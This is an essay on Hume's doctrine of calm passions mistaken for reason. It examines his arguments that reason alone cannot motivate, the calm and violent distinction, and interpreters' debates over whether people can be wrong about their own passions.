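# Hume on Calm Passions Mistaken for Reason

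## Hume's claim that reason alone cannot move us, and the case that seems to refute it

In the moral psychology of the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776), a calm passion is a desire or aversion that moves a person to act but stirs so little feeling that the person may mistake it for reason. Hume needed the notion to defend his broader claim that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and that all people's ends come from their desires, aversions and emotions. Ordinary experience seems to contradict him. People turn down a drink they want, or get out of bed for work they dislike, and say afterwards that reason overcame desire. Hume answered that a desire they had failed to notice moved these people too. Philosophers still dispute whether that answer saves his claim or only renames what everyone else calls reason.

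Hume first set out the doctrine in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Book I deals with the understanding, Book II with the passions, and Book III with morals. Book III came out nearly two years after the other two, according to Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary. The arguments about reason and action are in Book II, but Hume used their conclusion again in Book III. He argued that morality influences what people do and reason alone cannot, so morality does not come from reason alone. A convincing case of reason moving someone by itself would therefore damage his ethics as well as his account of motivation.

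### Passions and reason in Hume's sense

In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, Hume sorted everything in the mind into impressions and ideas, according to how forcefully it strikes us. Impressions are the forceful perceptions: sensations, passions and emotions as they first appear. Ideas are the faint images of these that we have in thinking. When Hume shut his eyes and thought of his room, he had ideas that matched the impressions he had felt while looking at it. He believed that anyone could tell them apart, since the difference is the familiar one between feeling and thinking. But he allowed that some impressions are "so faint and low" that we cannot distinguish them from ideas. His later defence of the doctrine about reason relies on something very similar to this seemingly minor concession.

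A passion is an impression that arises from an earlier impression or from an idea. In *Division of the Subject*, Hume used gout as an example. Its pain is a bodily sensation, and the grief, hope and fear that follow are passions. He counted desire, aversion, hope and fear among the direct passions, which arise immediately from good or evil, from pain or pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, he thought that these direct passions, together with instincts such as hunger, are what cause intentional action.

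The word "passion" can mislead a modern reader, who expects something turbulent. Philosophers of the period also recognised calm emotions and on the whole preferred them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *17th and 18th Century Theories of Emotions*. Hume uses the word for any desire, aversion or emotion, including one that a person barely feels.

Hume uses "reason" narrowly. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, he defined it as "the discovery of truth or falshood". We discover truths by demonstration, comparing ideas with one another as in mathematics, and from experience, chiefly by working out what causes what. In his later *Dissertation on the Passions*, he called this reason "in a strict sense" and distinguished it from the "popular sense" people use when they say that a man works hard at his profession "from reason". Here, a rationalist is someone who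 holds that reason alone can set an end and move a person to pursue it.

### Three arguments

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume set out to prove two claims against the common view that passion and reason fight for control of us and that the virtuous side with reason. The first is that "reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will", and the second is that reason "can never oppose passion in the direction of the will". In this report, "Hume's thesis" means the first claim together with its consequence that passions set the ends of action.

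Hume argued for this claim by going through the uses of reasoning. Demonstration concerns the relations between ideas, whereas willing something means trying to change the world, so a proof seems the wrong sort of thing to make anyone act. Arithmetic is useful, but it serves purposes we already have. A merchant adds up his accounts with a customer to learn what single sum will have the same effect, in paying his debts and going to market, as all the separate items together.

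Reasoning about causes and effects is closer to action. Hume held that the prospect of pain or pleasure from an object produces aversion or desire, which then spreads to whatever we believe will bring the object about or keep it away. We find these connections by reasoning, so when our reasoning changes, our actions change too. But the impulse comes from the prospect of pain or pleasure, and reasoning only directs it. Someone who cares about neither of two things will not care that one causes the other. Elizabeth Radcliffe, a Hume scholar, gives the example in The Philosophers' Magazine of a sleepy person who believes that coffee is a stimulant. The belief leads this person to drink coffee only if they want to stay awake.

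Hume claimed that reason alone cannot move us, but he accepted that it can excite a passion by showing us that a suitable object for it exists. Radcliffe imagines a mother who fears that kidnappers have killed her child, until the police call to say they have found him unhurt. Her new belief turns fear into joy because she already loves the child, and no reasoning gave her that love.

Hume argues from cases. He looked at what reasoning contributes when people act and found a prior interest each time. The argument is persuasive to the extent that no one finds a case without such an interest, so even one counterexample that is hard to explain away matters a great deal to him.

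For the claim that reason cannot oppose a passion, he argued from what opposition requires:

1. Only a contrary impulse can stop or slow the impulse of a passion.
2. A contrary impulse, had it operated by itself, would have been able to produce an action.
3. Reason alone cannot produce an action, as the survey of reasoning has shown.
4. So reason alone supplies no contrary impulse, and whatever holds a passion back must be something else.

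From this Hume concluded, in his most famous sentence, that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". The "ought" has puzzled readers, since he had just argued that reason could not be anything else. Mattey, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, suggests that he may have meant only that we ought to regard reason in this way. None of the other steps supports step 3, which Hume took entirely from the survey of cases. If the survey missed something, the argument about impulses cannot make up for it.

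Hume's remaining argument, which does not mention impulses, is that a passion cannot contradict reason because it represents nothing. He called a passion an "original existence," meaning that it is not a copy of anything. A man's anger does not represent some other thing, and neither does his thirst or his being more than five feet tall. Only an idea that misrepresents its object, as a false belief does, can contradict truth or reason. In Book III Hume extended the point to volitions and actions.

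Interpreters disagree about what kind of argument this is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as an a priori argument that reason cannot create or remove passions by assessing them, because they have no content of the kind that reason assesses. Hsueh Qu, of the National University of Singapore, thinks it rests on observation, since Hume had to look at passions to find that they are not copies. On either reading, it shows only that a passion cannot be false, and hence that reason cannot reject a desire in the way it rejects an opinion. It does not settle whether reasoning might produce an impulse in some other way, so Hume has to go back to the survey of cases for that.

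### The scratched finger

If passions cannot contradict reason, even monstrous preferences do not contradict it. Hume accepted this. He held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world" to a scratch on one's finger, to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger a slight uneasiness, or to prefer what one admits to be one's lesser good. Radcliffe argues that this view still allows every ordinary criticism of conduct, although readers sometimes take the remark about the scratch as indifference to how people behave. Letting others perish to save oneself a small inconvenience is still vicious, and skipping an urgent dental appointment is still imprudent. Hume denied only that these criticisms rest on reason.

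Hume allowed that people loosely call a passion unreasonable in two situations. In the first, the passion depends on a belief in something that does not exist; Mattey's example is the fear of a ghost. In the second, a person acts on a passion but chooses means that will not achieve its end. Hume said that in both situations the fault strictly lies in the judgement, and the passion gives way as soon as the judgement changes. For example, a man who longs for a piece of fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it once he is convinced that it tastes foul. He does not have to struggle against the longing, so reason and passion are not in combat.

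Hume never said how to judge a person who wants an end, knows the means and is able to use them, but does nothing. Some interpreters think he would have called this contrary to reason. Others take literally his claim that no action can be contrary to reason, and conclude that for him there are no rational requirements on conduct. Both groups agree that for Hume reason cannot evaluate ends.

### Whom Hume was arguing against

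Hume wrote as if most moral philosophers, ancient and modern, were against him. Mattey traces the idea of reason mastering the passions at least as far back as Plato's *Republic*, and the Stoics made it central. But the thesis that reason alone moves no one should have met little resistance. Radcliffe (2019), in *Ruly and Unruly Passions*, surveyed British and continental writers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and found few, if any, who thought that reason could produce an action without a passion. Even Ralph Cudworth and Samuel Clarke, the leading rationalists in ethics, thought passion was necessary. Clarke held that we can know without experience that some actions fit the rational order of the universe, but he did not think this knowledge could replace passion as a motive. Radcliffe therefore asks what Hume was trying to do, since nobody seemed to defend the view he attacked.

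Part of the answer is that many of these writers also agreed with Descartes and Malebranche that reason must govern the passions, which otherwise distort our notions of what is good. According to a review of Radcliffe's 2018 book *Hume, Passion, and Action* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hume's predecessors knew that reason needs the help of inclination to start an action, and Hume's original contribution was to add that it needs the same help to restrain one.

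John Locke's account shows how natural it once was to think that reason cannot start an action but can hold a passion back. On Mattey's summary, Locke held that some present uneasiness generally determines the will, but that we can suspend its effect when reason shows us that acting on it would bring a greater uneasiness. Hume almost seems to be answering Locke when he writes that reason, without an original influence on the will, cannot keep the mind "in suspence a moment". If Hume was right about impulses, reason cannot hold a passion back unless it can also start an action. His contemporaries had most cause to resist his claim that reason cannot oppose a passion, and the cases that count against it are cases of self-control.

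### The reluctant student

Qu describes such a case in *Hume's (Ad Hoc?) Appeal to the Calm Passions*. A student with a test coming up is invited to a party. She reluctantly stays in and revises because her reasoning leads her to think she should. As far as she can tell, she has a passion for going to the party and none for revising. If her experience is an accurate guide to what happened in her, reason gave her an end and moved her to pursue it against her desire.

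Nothing Hume had said up to this point answers the case of the student. Her wish to go out differs from the longing for the fruit, because she has learned nothing that makes the party less attractive. She still expects to enjoy it, may well be right, and still wants to go. Hume's point that a wish represents nothing and so cannot be false does not help, since she never thought hers was false. His argument about impulses now counts against him, because he conceded that if reason ever produced a contrary impulse, it would have to be able to cause actions as well as hinder them. So if reason kept the student at home, both of his claims are false.

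The obvious explanation is that she wants to pass the test, and Hume would have agreed. In the *Dissertation* he said that a man who is diligent "from reason" is really driven by a calm desire for riches. But the student reports no such desire, so a reply on Hume's behalf has to give grounds for thinking she has one anyway.

Hume's calm-passions reply is that she has a real desire to revise, one so quiet that she takes it for reason. He has to give some ground for believing that she has such a passion at all. He also has to explain why she does not notice it. This is harder for him than for a philosopher who thinks that people can have desires without feeling anything, because he classed passions among impressions, the perceptions that strike us with most force. Finally, he has to do both without assuming his own thesis. Suppose someone argues that she revised, that only passions move people,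 and that a passion must therefore have moved her. Her case puts the second step in doubt, and a rationalist has no reason to grant it. Qu believes that Hume can meet the charge of begging the question, but concedes for the sake of argument that many people in her position would say that a belief moved them.

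## What makes a passion calm

On Hume's account, the student stayed in because of a calm passion, so the explanation depends on what Hume meant by "calm". He distinguished calm from violent passions twice in the *Treatise*, and the two distinctions divide the passions differently.

The first comes at the start of Book II, where Hume classified the passions and the emotions that resemble them. He counted as calm the sense of beauty and deformity "in action, composition, and external objects", which covers our pleasure in a poem or a handsome building. *An Enquiry Concerning the Passions* (Merivale 2014) interprets beauty in action as what we respond to when we morally approve of what someone does. Hume counted love and hatred, grief and joy, and pride and humility as violent. He admitted at once that the division is "far from being exact", because music can carry a listener away and a passion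 can soften until the person hardly notices it. He kept the division because passions are generally more violent than the emotions that beauty arouses, and because he wanted some order in a large subject.

He also called the division "vulgar and specious", which sounds more dismissive now than Hume intended. The Hume scholar Don Garrett, in *Hume's Geography of Feeling in A Treatise of Human Nature*, explains that by "vulgar" Hume meant only common, and by "specious" attractive at first sight but easy to take for more than it is. Hume thought that some passions are calm and that people sometimes feel beauty violently, which a careless reader of the division could miss.

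Hume made the second distinction in his chapter on the motives of the will. There he listed certain calm desires: benevolence, resentment, the love of life, kindness to children, and a general desire for good as such. The sense of beauty is not on the list. In the next paragraph he also described resentment as a violent passion, writing that when someone injures him, he often wants that person to suffer, regardless of any gain or loss to himself.

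### A kind of passion, or a state of one?

Resentment appears on both the calm and the violent lists, which it could not do if calm passions were a separate kind. Hume's summary of his chapters on the will, in *The same subject continu'd*, settles the question for motives. He describes the affections that we call reason as "of the very same kind" as the violent ones, only calmer in their operation, and adds that a calm passion easily becomes violent. In this part of the *Treatise*, then, calmness is a state that a passion can be in.

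In the earlier passage, Hume does seem to be sorting kinds of feeling. Garrett reconciles the two passages by distinguishing a species of feeling from its individual occurrences. On his reading, the passions are the species that are usually violent, and desire is one of them, so a particular desire can be calm and still count as a passion. Merivale thinks Hume used "calm" and "violent" for two distinctions. The first separates moral and aesthetic feelings from the passions, and the second sorts the passions themselves. Hume called his calm desires "real passions", so they all count as violent under the first distinction.

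Whichever of them is right, the student's desire to revise is an ordinary desire that happens to be calm. It could be the same desire that kept her awake before her last exam. Hume does not have to invent a special class of motives for people who resist temptation.

It is less clear whether moral and aesthetic feelings are passions at all. Merivale reports that Norman Kemp Smith counted moral feelings as direct passions, Páll Árdal counted them as indirect ones, and Louis Loeb denied that they were passions. Merivale sides with Loeb. He argues that a passion can go wrong only through a mistake of fact, whereas our approval of a character or admiration for a poem is supposed to be impartial and has to meet a standard of taste.

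The classification matters because Hume's ethics requires morality to influence what people do. Rachel Cohon argues that moral feelings do not motivate us directly. She compares them with pride, humility, love and hatred, none of which moves anyone by itself. Love, for example, leads to action only by producing a desire for the other person's happiness. Merivale objects that she extends this claim to all the indirect passions, although ambition and malice plainly move people. But he thinks her conclusion needs only the first four. If she is right, a person might calmly approve of honesty for years and still need some further desire to behave honestly. The calm passions that matter most to Hume's reply are therefore the calm desires.

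### Calm but strong, violent but weak

In *Of the causes of the violent passions*, Hume warned against confusing a calm passion with a weak one, or a violent passion with a strong one. A passion is violent to the degree that it agitates or disorders the mind, and strong to the degree that it influences what the person does. He thought that a passion's violence often doesn't match its strength. Once a passion has become a "settled principle of action", it commonly stops producing agitation the person can feel, because everything else in the mind has come to give way to it.

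All four combinations are familiar:

- **Calm and strong:** a woman saves for her old age for thirty years and seldom gives it a thought.
- **Calm and weak:** her brother would quite like to learn Italian, and has never opened the book he bought.
- **Violent and strong:** a man smells smoke at night and runs into the street barefoot.
- **Violent and weak:** a nervous passenger grips the armrests in terror on every flight, but goes on flying whenever work requires it.

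Hume thought that violent passions are generally stronger than calm ones, in that they have more power over the will. He advised anyone who wants to push a man into action to work on his violent passions rather than on what people call his reason. But the student may be an exception, since her wish to go to the party can be the more violent of her two desires without being the stronger.

Whether a passion is direct or indirect is also a separate matter, since it depends on how the passion arises. Fear is direct, but pride is indirect because something pleasant makes us proud only if it is connected with us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on the Emotions* illustrates this with Mr Darcy, who is proud of his beautiful estate because it is his, while the same estate causes Elizabeth to feel love for him. His pride might be intense when a visitor first admires the house and barely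 noticeable on an ordinary morning. A fear of poverty can vary in the same way. According to the encyclopedia, Hume holds that indirect passions influence the will only through their effects on direct ones.

### What stirs a passion and what quiets it

Hume's account of what makes a passion violent rests mostly on the principle that any emotion accompanying a passion easily turns into it, even if the two were unlike at first. A passion therefore becomes more violent when something else is stirring the mind at the same time. Quarrels and jealousy, for example, are unpleasant and closely related to anger, but when a man is heartily in love they make him love more. Hume also noticed that politicians with news to break first make their listener curious and then delay, so that his impatience strengthens whatever passion the news arouses.

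Opposition makes a passion more violent. Two contrary passions cause more commotion than two passions of equal force that agree, and the commotion passes into the predominant one, which becomes more violent than it would have been unopposed. This is why, according to Hume, people want what is forbidden. An external obstacle has the same effect, because the effort to get past it excites the mind. So does uncertainty, since the mind turns quickly from one view to another and each view brings its own passion. Security and despair both calm a passion by ending the uncertainty. Obscurity stirs a passion up, because when we see only part of an object, the imagination works to complete it.

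Hume's account of opposition raises a difficulty for the calm-passions reply that he did not discuss. The student has two contrary passions, and her desire to revise wins. If the winner is the predominant passion, it should have absorbed the commotion and become violent, and she would almost certainly have noticed. Perhaps Hume meant by "predominant" whichever passion fills the mind at the time. The commotion would then have gone into her wish for the party, which fits both her report and his remark that a sense of duty tends to inflame the passions it fails to overcome. But in the same chapter he used "predominant inclination of the soul" for the kind of settled, quiet passion he would credit her with. That description suits a student who revises every evening without a struggle much better than one who does so reluctantly.

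A settled passion becomes calm mainly through custom. Hume argues in *Of the effects of custom* that when the mind turns to something unfamiliar, the "spirits" (a fine fluid that physiologists of his time supposed ran through the nerves) move with difficulty. The difficulty excites them, so anything new gives us more pleasure or pain than properly belongs to it. With repetition the novelty wears off and the passion subsides. But repetition also makes an action easier and then inclines us to do it. Hume concluded that custom strengthens active habits and weakens passive ones. A nurse in her twentieth year on the ward may feel much less at the sight of pain than she did in her first week, yet go to the patient more promptly. Custom has made her concern both calmer and stronger, so Hume can explain how the combination he most needs could arise.

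The remaining causes work through the imagination. The livelier our idea of some good or evil, the more violent the passion, and general ideas are less lively than particular ones. In *Of the influence of the imagination on the passions*, Hume gives the example of Themistocles, who told the Athenians that he had a plan that would greatly benefit the city but had to stay secret. They sent Aristides to hear it. The plan was to burn the fleet of the other Greek states, and Aristides reported that nothing could be more advantageous or more unjust. The Athenians rejected it unanimously. The historian Charles Rollin thought this extraordinary in a whole people, but Hume found it less remarkable because the Athenians knew of the advantage only in general terms. They had no picture of the burning ships or of the empire that would follow, so the temptation was less violent than it would otherwise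 have been.

Distance also weakens an idea. In *Of contiguity and distance in space and time*, Hume argued that when we think of something remote, our surroundings keep drawing our attention back to the present, and each interruption makes the idea fainter. A mirror broken at home upsets us more than a house on fire hundreds of leagues away. Distance in time weakens the passions more than distance in space. A merchant trading with the West Indies worries about events in Jamaica, but few people worry about what may happen to them in thirty years. Hume allowed for exceptions. We admire an object more when it is very ancient, and he endorsed La Rochefoucauld's remark that absence destroys weak passions and increases strong ones, as wind puts out a candle and fans a fire. As a rule, though, the same good produces a violent passion when it is near and a calm one when it is far off.

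These causes let Hume say something about the student that does not already assume his thesis. The party is tonight, and she can picture who will be there. The benefits of passing the test are further off, and she probably thinks of them in general terms, such as doing well. This gives us reason to expect that she would barely feel a desire for those benefits, but it is no evidence that she has one.

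### Do people feel a calm passion at all?

Philosophers disagree about whether a calm passion must be felt at all. Barry Stroud, Michael Smith and Daniel Shaw read Hume as saying that a person may have one and feel nothing. Several of his remarks suggest this. He said that calm desires are "more known by their effects" than by the feeling of them, and that a settled passion commonly produces no sensible agitation. He also said that people confuse calm passions with reason because reasoning produces no sensible emotion either. An unfelt passion resembles what many philosophers now mean by a desire. On a dispositional account, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to get it, whether or not one feels anything. On this reading of Hume, the student's testimony that she felt no wish to revise is not evidence against him, because she could have had the wish without feeling it.

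Read closely, the same sentences suggest that calm passions are felt, if only faintly. Hume wrote that calm desires produce "little emotion", which implies that they produce some. Saying that we know them more by their effects than by their feeling also implies that they have a feeling. Even the passion that has decayed almost to nothing is only "in a manner, imperceptible". He also held that calm passions, like violent ones, need a lively idea to excite them, because a mere fiction is too weak to "be attended with emotion". This would be an odd reason if calm passions came with no emotion.

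Hume's general account of the passions counts more heavily against the reading that calm passions are unfelt. He wrote that the sensations of pride and humility are "their very being and essence", so there is no pride without the pleasure. He said this only of those two, but he also thought that nobody could define any passion in words, and Garrett infers that Hume distinguished species of passion by how they feel. Hume held that every passion is an impression, and a passion that nobody felt would not be one.

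Hume's remark that a settled passion no longer produces any sensible agitation is hard to square with the felt reading. Garrett responds by distinguishing senses of "emotion". Hume sometimes used the word for an agitation of the mind that a person can feel, and sometimes for any mental feeling, which includes every passion. The agitation is a further impression that the passion helps to cause, and the two can then blend as colours do. Without the agitation, the passion keeps its own feel, but people are less conscious of it and forget it sooner. Garrett also points to Hume's claim that a slight agitation "secretly attends every idea", which shows that Hume already accepted that people ordinarily overlook some feelings. If Garrett is right, Hume can deny that calm passions agitate us without denying that we feel them, and the unfelt reading loses most of its textual support.

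Katharina Paxman (2015), in *Imperceptible Impressions and Disorder in the Soul*, also thinks that people feel their calm passions, but she distinguishes calm from violent passions by their effect on thought. Hume explained our mistake about calm passions by how little we feel them, yet he also claimed that we cannot be mistaken about our own impressions. Her solution to this tension is that a violent passion disrupts our natural or customary ways of thinking and a calm one does not, however much either makes us feel.

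Hume's wording often supports Paxman. He says that calm passions "cause no disorder in the soul", and also that they cause no disorder in the temper. Most of the causes he listed support her too, since novelty, opposition and uncertainty all disrupt the usual course of thought. Distance, on his account, also interrupts our thinking, yet it leaves the passion calmer. This is consistent with Paxman's view, because the disorder she has in mind is an effect of the passion, whereas the interruption from distance comes first and keeps the passion from growing.

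### Two cases

Suppose a father has a forty-year-old daughter who lives abroad. He telephones her on Sundays and has put some money aside for her, but for most of the week he does not think of her. He plainly still loves her during that time. The dispositional account explains this easily, because even asleep, he is disposed to drop everything if she needs him. If a passion has to be felt, Hume must say that the sleeping father is only prone to a passion he is not having. He can say so, but "passion" then covers less than we ordinarily mean by "love". But Hume's thesis does require an impulse when the father acts. The father should feel some faint tenderness as he transfers the money, and it is not obvious that he always does.

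The Sunday call also separates two versions of the felt reading. Merivale holds that both of Hume's distinctions rest on how intensely we feel something. Suppose the father is deeply happy to hear his daughter's voice, and his thoughts remain in order. If intensity is the measure, his love has become violent. For Paxman it is still calm, and Garrett would agree as long as the happiness does not agitate him. Paxman and Garrett seem closer to what Hume wanted, a passion that could guide a life without upsetting it. If a hospital rang at three in the morning, everyone would agree that the father's love and fear had become violent.

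Settled resentment is harder for all of these readings to explain. A shopkeeper has refused for twenty years to buy from a supplier who once cheated her, and she is no longer angry. Mere caution would produce the same refusal, so someone who holds that she need feel nothing has to say what else she would do that makes it resentment. Hume distinguished resentment by a desire for the other person's harm, independent of any advantage to oneself, so the test might be whether she would accept a loss to see the supplier fail. That is a good answer, but it identifies her passion entirely by her dispositions, and Hume identified passions by how they feel. On the felt reading, she would have to notice some coldness when his name comes up for her refusal to count as resentment.

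For Paxman, the problem is how the grudge affects the shopkeeper's judgement. She blames traffic when another supplier delivers late, but she blamed spite when this man did. If disorder means a departure from her usual way of thinking, the grudge causes none, because after twenty years this is how she usually thinks about him. Her resentment is therefore calm, and a calm passion can evidently distort a person's judgement for decades. If disorder meant thinking badly, the grudge would be violent even while she felt placid. Hume could not accept this second result, because calling a passion calm would then mean that it left her reasoning sound, which would bring back the contrast between reason and passion that he had set out to remove.

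As an interpretation of Hume, the view that people feel their calm passions is stronger than the view that they don't. The unfelt reading explains the case of the sleeping father more convincingly, but it attributes to Hume a kind of desire that has no place in his classification of the mind, and critics have used that against him. But on the felt reading, the student's desire to revise had at least a slight feel to it, so she could in principle have noticed it. Her report that she felt no such desire is then some evidence against Hume, and he has to explain how she overlooked it.

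## How a calm passion comes to be mistaken for reason

The student says that reason kept her at home, and Hume has to explain how she could be wrong about that. He did so in one paragraph of his chapter on the motives of the will, using general claims about how people tell one mental act from another. Set out in steps, Hume's argument runs:

1. People who do not examine their minds carefully take two mental acts to be the same if they cannot immediately tell them apart by feeling.
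2. Reasoning hardly ever produces an emotion that the person can feel.
3. Some desires, when they are calm, produce very little emotion either.
4. So people who do not examine their minds carefully cannot immediately tell these desires from reasoning.
5. So they take the desires for conclusions of reason, and suppose that the faculty that judges truth and falsehood produced them.

None of the five steps relies on Hume's thesis that reason alone never moves the will. A rationalist could accept them all and agree that people sometimes mistake a calm desire for reason, denying only that they do so every time reason seems to move them. The argument therefore explains how the student could have made this mistake but doesn't show that she did.

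### Do the premises hold?

Hume wrote that careless observers confuse every equally calm act of the mind with reason. Taken literally, this first premise is too broad, because picturing one's kitchen is calm and nobody mistakes it for reasoning. Something besides a similar feeling must encourage people to mistake a calm passion for reason.

Two things could lead the student to mistake a calm passion for reason. First, she did some reasoning when she worked out that an evening's revision would improve her mark. If a faint desire accompanied that reasoning, she would notice the reasoning more easily because she could put it into words. Second, she has learned to describe any such struggle as a combat between passion and reason, and her wish to go to the party is obviously a passion. Hume mentioned neither point in this paragraph, but he could accept both, and they make the premise more believable.

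The premise is also awkward for Hume because it applies only to people who judge "from the first view and appearance". He thought most moral philosophers believed in a combat of reason and passion, so he was accusing most of them of not looking carefully at their own minds. They may have taken the idea from ordinary speech without checking it, but he did not argue for this.

Hume allowed exceptions to the second premise. He said reasoning can please or trouble us in the "more sublime disquisitions of philosophy" and in the "frivolous subtilties of the schools", meaning the hair-splitting of university philosophers. There are surely other exceptions, since people enjoy crosswords and get worn out checking a long column of figures. But Hume needs reasoning to be calm only when people say it overcame a passion. For example, working out that the test is tomorrow and that a late night would be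 a bad idea doesn't thrill or tire anyone.

Reasoning can also lead to a frightening conclusion, as when a man adds up his debts and finds that he cannot pay them. Hume would trace the fear to the man's aversion to poverty, since the same calculation would leave him calm if the debts were a stranger's. So the premise is about how reasoning itself feels, apart from any passions its conclusions arouse.

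Reasoning may still feel like something. Qu points out that Hume defined a belief as a lively idea, and that we feel this liveliness. On this view, the student confuses two similar, quiet feelings.

Hume offered no argument for the third premise beyond saying that it was certain. But his view that the same desire can be calm or violent suggests a way to check his explanation. A mother who books her son's vaccination says it is the reasonable thing to do. If she jumps into a river to save him, she says she did it out of love. She wants to protect him both times, and the obvious difference is how agitated she is. This is what we should expect if people call a motive "reason" when it is calm. The evidence is not conclusive, because she also had more time to think about the vaccination, and that might be why she calls it reasonable.

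In the last step, the careless observer notices two similar feelings and infers that the same faculty produced both. Hume wrote that people have taken calm desires and reason to have the same "nature and principles." Qu notes that Hume used "principle" both for a general rule and for a cause or origin, and here he seems to mean an origin. Hume did not object to inferring similar causes from similar effects. The observer's mistake is to consider only how the desire feels and ignore how it affects his actions, which Hume thought tells us more.

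### The same confusion elsewhere in the *Treatise*

Hume had already used this kind of explanation in Book I. In his discussion of space and time, he claimed that we easily confuse two ideas when the mind does much the same thing in forming them. He used this to explain why people think they can conceive of time passing without change. Suppose we look at a motionless object at five o'clock and again at six. Our perceptions have changed in between, so the two views seem as far apart as they would if the object had changed too. We also know that the object could have changed as many times as our perceptions did. Hume thought that such similarities make us confuse the two cases and imagine that we have an idea of duration without change.

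Hume explained our belief in lasting physical objects in a similar way. In *Of scepticism with regard to the senses*, he observed that the mountains, houses and trees outside his window looked the same each time he opened his eyes. In his view, the mind moves so easily from one view to the next that we mistake the separate views for a single lasting object. In his chapter on personal identity, he argued that following a series of closely related perceptions feels almost the same as attending to one unchanging object. He thought this was why people believe in a self that stays the same through all their experiences.

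Hume's explanation of the mistake about calm passions follows this pattern. He also used the pattern to reach conclusions unrelated to motivation, so he did not invent it to deal with people like the student. Anyone who rejects the calm-passions reply because it attributes this kind of confusion to people must also reject much of Book I.

But in Book I, Hume had independent evidence that people were treating different things as the same. Anyone can shut their eyes and find that their view of the mountains is interrupted. In the student's case, the rationalist denies that she has a desire she could confuse with her reasoning. The parallel makes it more likely that she would confuse the two if she had both, but gives no reason to think she has the desire.

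Hume also thought that the mistake about calm passions was easier to correct than the belief in a lasting self, which he thought we keep returning to even after philosophy has shown us the error. He attributed the mistake about calm passions only to people without a "strict philosophic eye". This commits him to saying that a sufficiently careful observer in the student's position could tell her desire from her reasoning.

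### Can anyone be wrong about their own passion?

Hume seems to have ruled out this sort of mistake in Book I. He argued there that the senses could make us believe that objects exist independently of us only by deceiving us. He thought they cannot deceive us in this way because the mind's actions and sensations must "appear in every particular what they are, and be what they appear". He explicitly included the passions in this claim. The student's desire to revise is a passion, so it ought to appear to her as a desire and not as reason. Stroud concluded that Hume had contradicted himself.

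Hume also cannot easily say that the student had the desire without perceiving it. In the same chapter, he described sitting facing the fire and hearing a door turn on its hinges behind him. He had to suppose that the door still existed while he was not looking, because otherwise the noise would contradict all his past experience. But he said that we never need to suppose this about our passions. If a desire sent the student to her desk without her perceiving it, we would have to suppose that it existed unperceived, as Hume did with the door.

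Qu, in *Hume on Mental Transparency*, argues that there is no contradiction, because Hume meant only that we cannot be wrong about how a present perception feels. To apprehend a feeling, in Qu's sense, is just to have it, so no separate act of apprehension could go wrong. A belief about the feeling is a further perception, and Hume held that distinct perceptions can exist apart and have no necessary connection. The belief can therefore be false, or the person may form no belief at all. On this reading, the student felt her desire exactly as it was but mistakenly believed it was reason.

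Qu's interpretation fits with other mistakes that Hume thought people could make about their own minds. Hume said that habitual liars come to take their inventions for memories, and that someone who desires 999 pounds can think he desires a thousand. If Hume had thought that we could never be wrong about our own minds, he would have contradicted himself throughout his work.

Other interpreters limit Hume's claim differently. Donald Baxter thinks it covers only perceptions that we recognise as perceptions, not those we take for external objects. Qu replies that the man who wants 999 pounds knows that he has a desire and is still wrong about it. James Baillie hints at another limit, that we cannot be wrong about a perception if we examine it carefully. This would fit what Hume said about the strict philosophic eye. Qu objects that Hume called such errors impossible without making care a condition,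 and that care makes a person reliable but not infallible.

Even so, Qu finds a useful model in Baillie's suggestion that a refined observer could detect a calm passion among more violent ones. It resembles a story Hume took from *Don Quixote*, in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of wine. One detects a slight taste of leather and the other of iron, and everyone laughs at them until the empty cask turns out to contain an old key on a leather strap. Qu thinks a practised observer could tell a calm passion from reason in the same way, since Hume said only that people cannot distinguish them immediately.

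The key proved the tasters right, but someone who reports a faint desire has no similar proof. Examining the desire more closely may not help either. Hume wrote in his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that the finer sentiments "easily escape us, when surveyed by reflection".

Another example from the *Enquiry* is a problem for Qu's solution. A man who has suddenly lost the use of his arm tries to move it. Hume says the man is as conscious of a power to move it as a healthy man would be. The paralysed man has no such power and "consciousness never deceives", so Hume concludes that neither man is conscious of any power. On Qu's reconstruction, the paralysed man compares his present effort with his memory of efforts that succeeded. They feel the same, so he concludes that they are the same impression.

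This looks much like the inference Hume criticised in careless observers, who feel no difference between a calm desire and reasoning and conclude that there is none. Hume can accept the first inference and reject the second only if the two efforts feel exactly alike, whereas the calm desire and the reasoning feel slightly different. His account allows for this, since he held that we usually recognise a resemblance at first sight but cannot judge degrees of a quality exactly when they are very close. The difference between the student's desire and her reasoning must therefore be real but small enough for her to overlook. If she looked as carefully as anyone could and still found no difference, Hume's treatment of the paralysed man would commit him to saying that she had felt only one kind of thing.

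A person who is unsure what to call a feeling can still describe it. *Self-Knowledge and Hume's Phenomenology of the Passions* (2021) finds in Hume the resources for a sceptical kind of self-knowledge, in which we say how a passion feels without always having to identify its type. The article distinguishes four aspects of the feeling: whether it is pleasant or painful, calm or violent, invigorating or softening, and whether it is directed towards a particular action. The student might say that her feeling was calm and slightly unpleasant, and that it drew her towards her desk.

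This fits Qu's view that we are surer of how a passion feels than of how to classify it. It also gives the student something besides calmness to look for, since a pull towards her desk would be some evidence of a desire. But a rationalist could answer that being moved by reason feels like that too. Any caution the student needs before calling the feeling reason also applies to Hume when he calls it a passion.

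### What exactly does the student get wrong?

The phrase "mistaking a passion for reason" can describe three different errors. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara each stay in to revise because of a calm desire to pass the test.

Anna overlooks the passion. If someone asks her what she wants to do that evening, she mentions only the party. She feels a slight pull towards her desk but forms no belief about it, which Qu's reading of Hume allows. Ben notices the pull and knows it got him to his desk, but he mistakenly calls it reason. Clara knows she wants to pass and calls this a desire, but she wrongly thinks it didn't cause her to revise. She says she revised because she saw that she ought to, and that she would have revised even if she had not cared about the result.

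Ben's mistake doesn't undermine Hume's view, because he and Hume agree about what moved him and disagree only about what to call it. But if Ben also says that his reasoning created the desire, he is claiming that reason gave him a new end. Hume would then have to show that Ben is wrong about where the desire came from as well as what to call it.

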